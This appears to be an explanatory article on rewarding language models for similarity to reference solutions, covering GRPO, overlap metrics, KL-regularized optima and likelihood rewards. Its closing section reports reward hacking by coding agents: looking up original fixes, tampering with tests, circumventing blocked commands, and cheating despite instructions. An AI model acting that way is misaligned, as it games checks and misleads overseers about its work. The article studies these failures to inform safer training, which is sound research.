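# Rewarding similarity to a reference solution: a brake on unexpected strategies or a tax on capability?

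## How a reward compares an answer with a reference solution

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several outputs for a prompt, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In some training runs, the program scores an output by comparing it with a stored reference solution, such as the answer to a maths problem, a summary written by a person, or the patch a developer used to fix a bug. A reward that rises as the output gets closer to the reference is a similarity reward. It can give a correct solution a lower score for being unlike the reference, even though nobody specified a preference for familiar solutions as a goal. That preference may usefully discourage strategies that the developers did not expect. It may instead limit the model's capability, since good ideas are often unexpected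 too. Or it may be a minor side effect of a reward that is easy to compute and works well enough.

### Sampling, scoring and the advantage

A language model has no single answer to a prompt. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeated draws from those probabilities give different outputs. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns that variety into a training signal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and much recent work on the rewards described below uses it. For each prompt the procedure draws a group of outputs, computes a reward for each, and converts the rewards into advantages:

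advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that output, and a negative one lowers it. The older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs for each question; many later runs draw 8 or 16.

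Only the comparison within the group matters. Training makes a poor output more likely if the others in its group are worse. If every output in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, therefore filtered out most of the maths problems that the model always or never solved.

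Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in graded scores count as much as large ones. Three outputs with similarities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and so do three outputs with similarities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. A difference of a few characters can therefore affect the model's training as much as the difference between a near copy and an unrelated text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general form of this bias, which gives extra weight to prompts whose outputs vary little in reward, and notes a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it, however, gives less weight to hard questions on which only a few outputs succeed.

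A reference solution is different from the "reference model" that appears in many papers on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from example answers. This starting model is the base policy, "policy" being the field's word for whatever chooses the outputs. Many GRPO runs add a penalty for drifting away from the base policy's probabilities, known as KL regularization. *DeepSeekMath* and many later papers call the base policy the "reference model", and *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses both a developer's patch and a "reference policy" in the same training objective. A reference solution is one text that answers one prompt, while a base policy is a model that gives some probability to every possible answer to every prompt. An output can be close to the base policy and far from the reference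 solution, for instance when the model usually writes a function differently from how the developer wrote it.

### Matching a final answer or a whole output

The simplest comparison is all or nothing. In mathematics the reward commonly takes the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives:

reward = 1 if the output's answer is equivalent to the stored answer, 0 otherwise

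In the maths stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, the model reasons at length and then puts its answer in a box. A rule-based program extracts the boxed answer and checks it against the stored one. A program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct is called a verifier. Its quality matters a good deal here, because a verifier that doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number can produce a false negative, a correct output that earns no reward. The team also left out proof problems, which are hard to verify, and multiple-choice questions, which are easy to guess.

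This reward depends almost entirely on whether the boxed answer agrees with the stored one. The only constraint on the reasoning in that run was a penalty for switching languages partway. A model that reaches the correct answer of 42 through a symmetry argument earns 1, and so does a model that works through every case or makes two errors that cancel.

Exact match of a whole output looks almost the same on paper:

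reward = 1 if the output is identical to the reference solution, 0 otherwise

An exact-match reward can compare only the final answer, which leaves the method free, or it can compare the whole output. When the whole output is a single name or date, the two rewards are equivalent. When it is a program or a paragraph, the whole-output reward also compares the method, and nearly every correct output becomes a false negative because there are so many correct ways to write it. Both rewards are called "exact match", so anyone making a claim about how exact match affects a model's originality needs to specify what had to match.

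All-or-nothing rewards also have a practical weakness, which is that an output that almost matches gets no more reward than one that is far off. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward designs for models of under a billion parameters that search for answers to factual questions. Training on exact match alone came out worst with each of three random seeds, even when exact match was the measure of success. The gains came from a graded reward, token F1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the output's words that occur in the stored answer and the share of the stored answer's words that occur in the output. The result covers one small setting, but it shows why a developer might want partial credit even for short answers.

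### Scoring overlap with a whole text

For longer texts, developers have mostly borrowed measures that other people built for other purposes. BLEU comes from machine translation. It uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, with n from 1 to 4:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference solution, p₂ is the same share for pairs of consecutive words, and so on. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference solution. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference solution and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference solution and c is the length of the output. An output half as long as the reference solution thus loses about 63 per cent of its score. Because the formula multiplies the four shares, the score is zero if any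 of them is zero, which often happens with short outputs. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained chat models with BLEU as the reward, applies smoothing to avoid this.

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a software package from 2004, built it on the longest common subsequence, or LCS: the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference solution has m words and the output has n, then

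recall R = LCS / m, precision P = LCS / n, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The constant β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n). In one of Lin's examples, the reference sentence is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares two and rightly scores lower, at 0.5. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, even though it doesn't make the gunman the killer.

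Programmers have a tool of their own for comparing texts, the SequenceMatcher class in Python's *difflib* module. It finds the longest unbroken block that two sequences share, then repeats the search in the pieces to the left and right of that block. Its similarity ratio is

ratio = 2M / T

where M is the number of matched elements (characters, when the inputs are plain strings) and T is the combined length of both sequences. Wei and colleagues used this ratio to score a model's patch against the developer's, with −1 for output in the wrong format. The module's documentation offers a rule of thumb that a ratio above 0.6 means a close match. It also warns that the result can depend on which sequence comes first: "tide" against "diet" gives 0.25, and "diet" against "tide" gives 0.5. For sequences of 200 elements or more, a default setting treats very common elements as junk during matching,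 so the score of a long patch may hinge on whether someone switched that setting off.

All these formulas compare only the text. Consistently renaming variables lowers the score without changing the program's behaviour, while replacing "<" with "<=" may break the program but hardly changes the score. In its software-repair stage, *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a reward that depends less on wording. A patch earns 1 if it matches the developer's text exactly, 0 if it leaves the code unchanged, and −1 if it cannot be parsed. For any other patch, the reward is the probability that a second language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the two patches are similar in meaning. Rewording should therefore lower the reward less. But the comparison is still with the developer's patch, so a repair that takes a different approach to the bug scores well only if the second model rates it as similar in meaning.

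### Three candidates for a one-line function

A small example brings the pieces together. The task is to return the smallest item in a list. The reference solution is `return sorted(items)[0]`, which sorts the list and takes the first element. The model produces three candidates:

- A: `return min(items)`, which is correct for every non-empty list and uses a different method.
- B: `return sorted(items)[1]`, which returns the second item in sorted order and is therefore wrong for nearly every list.
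- C: `return 3`, which ignores the list.

Suppose the developers also have one test, which checks that the code returns 3 for the list 5, 3, 8. An execution-based reward depends on what code does when run, usually on whether it passes tests. The table compares this reward with the similarity measures. For BLEU and ROUGE-L, each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, and β is 1.

| Reward | A: different and correct | B: similar and wrong | C: hard-coded |
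|---|---|---|---|
| The single test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage from the test | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| difflib ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| GRPO advantage from the ratio | −0.01 | +1.23 | −1.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Exact match of the whole line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference solution has 23 characters. Candidate A has 17 and shares 14 of them with the reference, namely "return" with the space after it and "(items)", so its ratio is 28/40. Candidate B shares 22 of its 23 characters, which gives 44/46. Candidate C shares only "return" and the space, which gives 14/31. The mean of the three ratios is 0.703. The standard deviation is 0.206, dividing by the number of outputs as in the formula that *DemoPSD* (2026) gives for GRPO. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of divisor affects the estimate. Dividing by one less than the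 number of outputs would give normalized scores of about +1.01 for B, −0.01 for A and −0.99 for C, which leaves their order unchanged.

Candidate C is a case of reward hacking because it earns full reward from the test in a way that the developers did not intend and would reject. Such a weak test is plausible. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that many of the test cases used in training are unreliable measures of correctness because language models write them. The similarity reward sharply lowers C's score because a hard-coded number looks nothing like the developer's line, so it acts as a brake on the trick even though nobody foresaw it.

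But the same reward also holds back candidate A, a novel correct solution, meaning one that solves the task in a way unlike the reference solution. A reward based on the test would have raised A's probability, but the ratio gives it almost no reinforcement. Candidate B, the only one of the three that fails the test, is reinforced most strongly. A's advantage is near zero partly because of the other candidates in the group. If the model had produced the reference solution in place of C, the advantages would be +0.86 for the reference solution, +0.54 for the wrong B and −1.40 for the correct A.

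The two kinds of reward also need different repairs. A second test with a different smallest item would expose C and leave A as the only candidate with a positive advantage. The natural repair for the similarity reward is to add a second reference solution and score each output against the one it resembles more. Lin recommends the same for summaries, since each added reference widens the range of acceptable alternatives. With `return min(items)` as the second reference, A scores 1 and ranks highest, but B still scores 0.96 and earns an advantage of +0.59. Adding reference solutions protects correct alternatives that somebody thought to write down, but does little about errors that look right.

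A one-line example overstates how much ranking by similarity differs from ranking by correctness. In a real group, many wrong patches will also look unlike the developer's, so the two rankings will largely agree. But the example understates the problem with small errors, since a wrong digit lowers the similarity score by 0.04 in a line of 23 characters and by only 0.0005 in a patch of 2,000.

### Why developers use such rewards

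The computing resources and time needed to run tests are a large part of why developers would reward similarity instead. To run a model's code safely, they put each attempt in its own container, an isolated environment with the right software installed. In the set-up of *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a batch of 16 tasks with 8 attempts each needs 128 containers in parallel for a single update of the model. *SWE-World* (2026) calls container-based training "expensive and brittle", because starting and managing the containers uses memory, processor time and storage and often destabilizes the training system. Even contest problems, whose programs are short and self-contained, take time to check. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports about 20 minutes of checking per batch on eight server nodes before the work was reorganized, and about 7 minutes afterwards.

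Ordinary software is harder still, because much of it comes without a ready environment to run it in. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, managing containers had limited earlier projects to roughly 10,000 training tasks. Comparing two texts needs no environment, and any public bug fix can serve as a reference solution. *Nemotron-Cascade* varied its reward by task, matching final answers in maths, running tests for contest code, and using similarity to the developer's patch for software repair.

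Other tasks, such as writing a poem or summarising a meeting, can't have a checker because no program can run the answer to see whether it works. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) trains on both with a reward that is 60 per cent word-overlap F1 and 40 per cent ROUGE-L. Some coding tasks have the same problem. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) list code completion, where the target is often a fragment that cannot run alone, and plain-language descriptions of programs, where success usually means agreement with an existing description.

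Masud and colleagues find that rewards for software tasks as a whole are still based mostly on execution rather than similarity. They advise developers to base rewards on execution wherever tests are available and practical to run, and to add similarity when too few attempts pass for the model to learn from. Where no test exists, they accept similarity as the main reward but warn against treating a high score as evidence that the code is correct.

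## Why similarity rewards favour familiar solutions

A preference for familiar solutions follows from the objective that training maximizes, and a short derivation shows how strong it is.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the goal of KL-regularized training is the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y ranges over all possible outputs, r(y) is the reward for an output, and π₀ is the base policy. The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the base policy. It is zero when both policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as π moves probability to outputs that the base policy rarely produces. The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

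The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, builds in this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and sets the derivative for each output to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. The best policy is therefore the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. When two outputs are compared, Z cancels:

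new odds of B over A = old odds × exp((r_B − r_A) / β)

In the one-line example, the similarity ratio was 0.70 for the correct `return min(items)`, 0.96 for the wrong `return sorted(items)[1]` and 0.45 for the hard-coded exploit `return 3`. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of the wrong solution over the correct one by about 13, and the odds of the correct solution over the exploit by about 12.

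To see how these factors affect a whole policy, suppose the base policy writes A 80 per cent of the time, the reference solution 10 per cent, C 9 per cent and B 1 per cent. The table gives the best policy for several values of β, and for the single test that the reference solution, A and C all pass.

| Output | Base policy | Similarity, β = 1 | Similarity, β = 0.1 | Similarity, β = 0.01 | Test, β = 0.1 |
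|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 10% | 13.3% | 68.2% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| A: different and correct | 80% | 78.6% | 27.2% | under 0.1% | 80.8% |
| B: similar and wrong | 1% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C: hard-coded | 9% | 6.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 9.1% |

At β = 0.1, the similarity reward almost eliminates the exploit, but it also cuts the share of the novel correct solution by two thirds and more than quadruples the share of the wrong near-copy. An execution-based reward removes the near-copy, which fails the test, and keeps the other three outputs in the proportions they had under the base policy, because outputs with equal rewards get equal factors. A similarity reward shifts the proportions among passing outputs towards the reference.

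With no KL term (β = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A similarity reward is highest for the reference solution, so the best policy always outputs it, whereas under an execution-based reward every mixture of passing outputs is equally good in theory.

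Pass-or-fail rewards can also narrow a model's outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty opposes the pressure without removing its source. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very simple language models learned from a pass-or-fail reward, starting from eight random base models. Each time, nearly all outputs became valid while their variety fell towards zero. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, a similarity reward determines which passing solution survives before training starts.

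Adding a test to the similarity reward partly fixes this. Suppose the reward is the test result plus w times the similarity ratio. B fails the test and now scores much lower, but the reference solution and A both pass, so only the similarity term separates them. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that term multiplies the odds of the reference over A by only 1.35. With β = 0, the best policy still copies the reference, no matter how small w is.

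All of this describes where training would end if it searched perfectly, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. A model that never sorts a list to find its smallest item won't learn to do so from the ratio alone, and will drift towards whichever of its own outputs looks most like the developer's line.

### How GRPO changes the size of the effect

Fan notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective above. For GRPO, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what it aims for instead. They looked for stationary policies, meaning policies that further training would leave unchanged, and ignored the clipping that limits the size of each update. The exponential factor disappears. In its place is

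π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − x(y) / β)

where x(y) is the expected advantage of the output minus the average expected advantage under the same policy.

The consequences are easiest to see in groups of two, where the better output always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference in reward. For a prompt with only two possible outputs, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better-rewarded one ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β, provided its probability under the base policy is above zero. With β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, that probability is at least 96 per cent.

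Suppose A and B were the only two possible outputs, and the base policy produced B, the wrong one, 1 per cent of the time. With β = 0.04, the exponential formula would raise B's share to 86 per cent, and GRPO would raise it to 96 per cent. If B's similarity exceeded A's by only 0.01, the exponential formula would raise B's share from 1 to just 1.3 per cent, but GRPO would still raise it to 96 per cent.

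In larger groups, the size of the reward gaps matters again when there are more than two possible rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation has another effect. Vojnovic and Yun show that it amounts to multiplying β by the spread of rewards under the current policy. As outputs converge on the reference solution, that spread shrinks, which weakens the pull of the base policy. Dropping the division and using the ordinary KL divergence as the penalty restores the exponential form. Real runs stop long before they reach a stationary policy, so these figures indicate the direction of the pressure but don't predict the result of a run.

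### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

If the base policy gave every output the same probability, the factor π₀ would drop out of the optimum. Only the reward would remain, in the form of a distribution that Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, call the exponentiated payoff distribution:

q(y | y*) = exp(r(y, y*) / τ) / Z

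Here y* is the reference solution, r(y, y*) is the similarity of an output to it, and τ is the temperature, which plays the same role as β. The distribution peaks at the reference and falls as outputs become less similar to it. For any other base policy, the optimum is the product of π₀ and q, rescaled. In this sense a similarity reward acts like a second prior, centred on the reference, which training multiplies by the model's original distribution over outputs.

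Norouzi and colleagues used q to connect reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of given example answers. It raises the probability of the reference solution and treats every other output as equally wrong, whether it differs by one word or by all of them. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and grades what comes out. The two look unrelated, but if p is the model's distribution, they minimize KL divergences between p and q in opposite directions:

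reinforcement learning: KL(p ‖ q)

supervised learning: KL(q ‖ p), with τ = 0

At τ = 0, q puts all its probability on the reference solution. This special case is ordinary supervised training, in which solutions similar but not identical to the reference receive no reward.

Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), keeps the supervised direction but sets τ above zero. For each example, the program draws an altered copy of the reference from q and trains the model on it as if it were the right answer. In their experiments, r was minus the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. On TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences, the error rate in recognizing speech sounds fell from 22.2 per cent with ordinary supervised training to 19.9 per cent with RAML at τ = 0.9. In English-to-French translation, the average BLEU score rose from 36.5 to 36.9 at τ = 0.85. Higher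 values of τ gave worse results in both tasks.

At the temperature that worked best for speech, the model almost never trained on an unaltered reference, so learning from similarity doesn't have to mean memorizing one text. But the method spreads probability over texts a few edits away from the reference. Whether those texts are any good depends on the task, since one wrong character may stop a program from running, while one wrong sound leaves a transcript nearly right.

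Fan describes another supervised route, in which developers sample outputs from the base policy, weight each one by exp(r/β), and fine-tune on the weighted set. This aims at the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. In the one-line example, each wrong B in the training data would count as much as 13 copies of the correct A. Few people would deliberately build a supervised dataset that way, but reinforcement learning with this reward aims at the same result.

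### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A bonus for similarity doesn't have to change which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, never does. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds a bonus at each step:

bonus = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and can be 1 for a task as short as writing one output. For a language model, a state is the prompt and the text so far. Summing the bonuses over a whole output adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, which leaves Φ(end) − Φ(start). If all finished outputs have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every answer to the prompt.

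Suppose Φ is the similarity of the text so far to the reference solution. The model then gains a bonus as its text comes to resemble the reference, and loses the whole bonus at the last token. A and B end up with the same total, so an underlying reward such as a test decides between them. The bonuses along the way may still speed up learning. An ordinary similarity reward has no final deduction, so A keeps its 0.70 and B its 0.96, and the difference goes into the exponent.

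A similarity bonus that is taken back by the end of the output has no effect in the usual form of GRPO, which gives each complete output one score. The bonuses and deductions add up to the same total for every output in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. Developers who want similarity to guide learning without changing its goal would need an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

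### How far the word "prior" fits

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and enough data will usually overwhelm it. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized optimum as a Bayesian update in which the base policy is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. A similarity reward is therefore part of the evidence. More training brings the model closer to an optimum that contains the preference, so it strengthens the preference rather than overwhelming it. If developers used the fully trained model as a new base policy and repeated the procedure with the same reward, the factor of 13 in favour of wrong B over correct A would become 169.

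A similarity reward also differs from a prior in the everyday sense because it contains no general belief, such as that conventional code is safer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learned reward models, which put human judgement into a reusable evaluator, with rewards that keep it in the target attached to each task. Similarity rewards are of the second kind, so they favour solutions close to a different reference for each prompt. "Familiar" here means close to what one developer wrote for one bug, which may be unusual for other developers and for the model. In the table above, the reward made A less likely even though A was the base policy's usual answer. If a developer's repair was ingenious, the same reward would favour ingenuity on that prompt.

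When people use the finished model, there is no reference solution or score, so the output depends on what the model generalized from many training prompts, each with its own reference. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) analyses this for RAML. With enough data, the trained model's most probable output is approximately the one with the highest expected similarity to the references that might accompany the prompt. The same output maximizes expected reward in reinforcement learning without a KL term.

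Rewarding similarity differs from training a model to imitate people. Suppose that 60 per cent of developers given the one-line task write `return sorted(items)[0]` and 40 per cent write `return min(items)`. With enough data, supervised training would reproduce the 60–40 split. Under the similarity ratio, the sorting line has an expected score of 0.88 and the `min` line 0.82, so the best policy always sorts. The wrong line `return sorted(items)[1]` has an expected score of 0.85, higher than the correct `min` line, because it closely resembles the majority's solution. This happens even though the policy isn't given a particular reference solution to copy.

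Ma and colleagues also trained models to recognize names, parse sentences and translate. RAML did better on the measures it was trained to improve, while ordinary maximum likelihood training produced more exact matches. That fits the theory, because an output that compromises between several plausible references can be close to all of them without matching any.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

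Some recent methods reward similarity without comparing two texts. The model writes out its reasoning, the training program puts the reference answer after it, and the reward depends on how probable the model makes that answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions. Their main candidate is the log-probability

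R = log π(a* | p, z)

where p is the prompt, z the model's reasoning and a* the reference answer.

VeriFree, an earlier method, uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, not its logarithm. This equals the average reward the model would get from exact match if it sampled many answers after the same reasoning, so VeriFree optimises the same objective as exact match, with a less noisy signal. JEPO samples several pieces of reasoning for one prompt, averages the probability of the reference answer across them, and takes the logarithm of that average.

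*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, because their product would be too sensitive to a single unexpected word. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so that the reward reflects what the reasoning contributed.

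The gradient of the log-probability reward, which gives the direction of each training update, shows how close this kind of reinforcement learning is to imitation:

∇J = E[ log π(a* | p, z) ∇log π(z | p) + ∇log π(a* | p, z) ]

The expression has two terms because the model's parameters affect both the reasoning it writes and the probability it then gives to the reference answer. The left-hand term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The right-hand term is SFT, which directly raises the probability of the reference answer, whatever reasoning came before.

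Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short final answers, they trained with about 7,000 problems, groups of 32 and a very weak KL penalty. The results for the Llama model were as follows:

| | Before training | Binary reward | Log-probability | VeriFree | SFT without reasoning |
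|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, most probable tokens | 17.1% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 44.2% | 14.4% |
| Success, sampled tokens | 10.8% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 10.0% |
| Perplexity of the reference answer | 67.3 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Length of reasoning, in tokens | 327 | 321 | 299 | 314 | 5 |

The success rates in the top row come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. There the log-probability reward matched a binary reward for correct answers, since the 0.6-point gap is no larger than the variation between the two training runs behind each figure. When the model sampled its tokens instead, the log-probability reward fell almost 7 points behind because of its logarithm. This reward favours low perplexity, which means a high probability for the reference answer, and the logarithm penalises a model severely for giving that answer almost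 none. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the model therefore spreads some probability over every plausible answer, which makes it less confident when wrong but also more likely to sample a wrong answer.

For short answers, then, rewarding the probability of a reference answer barely reduced performance as long as decoding was greedy. The model still wrote about 300 tokens of reasoning, and the reward placed no direct constraint on its method. Two other groups found similar results. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained Qwen models that averaged 31.49 per cent on maths and science with a log-likelihood reward and 31.48 with a binary one. On general-knowledge tests, the log-likelihood reward led by 36.37 to 34.56. Yu and colleagues reported an average of 53.6 on seven benchmarks for RLPR, against 52.6 for a rule-based verifier and 49.4 for VeriFree. RLPR's update has no SFT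 term, so the good results don't depend on direct imitation of the answer.

The results were very different for long proofs, where the reference is a whole text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on about 50,000 proofs. The Llama model's reasoning before each proof fell from an average of 474 tokens to about 9, several of which were formatting. Its perplexity on the reference proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same as SFT reached with no reasoning. The Qwen model's reasoning fell from 226 tokens to about 5, and it also matched SFT. With almost no reasoning left to reinforce, the training signal came almost entirely from the supervised term.

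With VeriFree, the model kept its reasoning on the proofs but learned nothing. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so the reward is effectively zero whatever the model writes. Using the logarithm of the probability solves that problem by giving partial credit, but the credit is for resembling one particular text.

The reasoning collapsed partly for reasons other than the preference for familiar solutions. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference proof, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning from the start. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the reference proofs less probable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried getting the model used to reasoning before proofs. It then kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning but still did no better than SFT. They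 note that JEPO's developers, who trained about ten times longer, eventually surpassed SFT on long answers, so the collapse may not be permanent.

The tie with SFT also depends on how Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored the models. They had no checker for the proofs, so they used the probability each model gave to the reference text, which measures how well the model predicts a particular author's proof. A model that had learned to prove the same theorems by a different route would have gained nothing on this measure, and could have scored worse.

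## The case for similarity as a brake on unexpected strategies

An execution-based reward depends only on the result. If a patch makes the tests pass, the model earns the same reward whether it repaired the bug, wrote code that recognizes the tests' inputs, or tampered with the tests. Developers can block the exploits they think of, but the ones they miss still earn full reward. A similarity reward gives little to any output that looks nothing like a competent person's solution, so it discourages an exploit even if nobody thought of it in advance.

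The two rewards also lead to different results under heavy optimization. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that any test suite is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two because a stronger model finds more ways to pass the tests without doing the job. By contrast, the similarity ratio from Python's *difflib* has a single best output, the reference solution, which a developer has already accepted. A model that optimized this ratio perfectly would be unoriginal, but its outputs on the training prompts would be predictable.

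Developers mostly reward similarity because it takes few resources, and few researchers, if any, have defended it as a safety measure. The case for it combines findings on reward hacking with conservatism, the idea that a system is safer when it stays close to behaviour that people already trust. Two older safety proposals, quantilizers and pessimistic imitation, apply the same idea to an agent's choice of actions.

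The closest experiment is in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026). They trained one model both to plant bugs in working programs and to repair them. In the basic version, all the rewards came from tests. The model earned credit for planting a bug that made a test fail and that it could repair only some of the time. It drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unlike those in real code, and its success at repairing human-written bugs rose and then fell. Choi and colleagues then added a reward for planting bugs that resembled those in a collection of 900 realistic ones. They also tried mixing bugs from the collection into the repair training.

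On 508 bugs kept out of training, the basic version repaired 29.1 per cent. Adding the similarity reward alone raised this to 30.9 per cent, or about nine more bugs. Mixing in realistic bugs alone gave 29.5 per cent, and the two changes together gave 36.1 per cent. Rewarding similarity can therefore help limit drift that tests don't detect. But the reward applied to the planted bugs, while the repairs only had to pass tests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the solution itself is rewarded for similarity. The effect also depended on which bugs were in the collection. When it contained only human-written bugs, the model did better on human-written bugs and worse on those from language models.

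Two teams working on open-ended writing argue that references limit reward hacking, though their tasks have no tests to compare with. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded chat models for using key words from reference answers in the right order and for matching features of style such as length. Responses grew longer at first and then settled, whereas training with a learned reward model kept favouring longer ones. The *Echo-N1* team (2025) gave its AI companion a reward for empathy only when a judge model preferred the response to a reference answer. The team describes this as a hard constraint that prevents reward hacking, such as optimizing only for a superficial style, but the design rewards responses for beating the reference rather than resembling it.

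### Exploits that pass the tests

A brake is worth more if outcome rewards often lead to exploits, and in recent coding models they do. The Qwen team trained a model on software bugs with tests as the reward, then evaluated it on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs that developers have already fixed. A monitoring program searched the record of each attempt for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. In a second training run, the team penalized those steps. The averages were as follows:

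| | Tests only | Tests and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious steps | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious steps | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first model is better if judged by the tests alone, but on SWE-bench Verified, one of the three versions, more than half of its passes involved a suspicious step. The same monitor defines a clean pass and supplied the penalties, so the second model may use exploits that the monitor misses. The team did keep adding new patterns to the monitor during training.

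Evaluators outside the companies have run into the same problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

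*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys many such reports and finds that agents often look for another route when developers close one. When the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Asking a model not to cheat may not help either. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the figure unchanged. Rogero also cites Anthropic's finding that models that learned to hack rewards became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. If that holds generally, a reward that discouraged exploits during training would also prevent some of this deception and sabotage.

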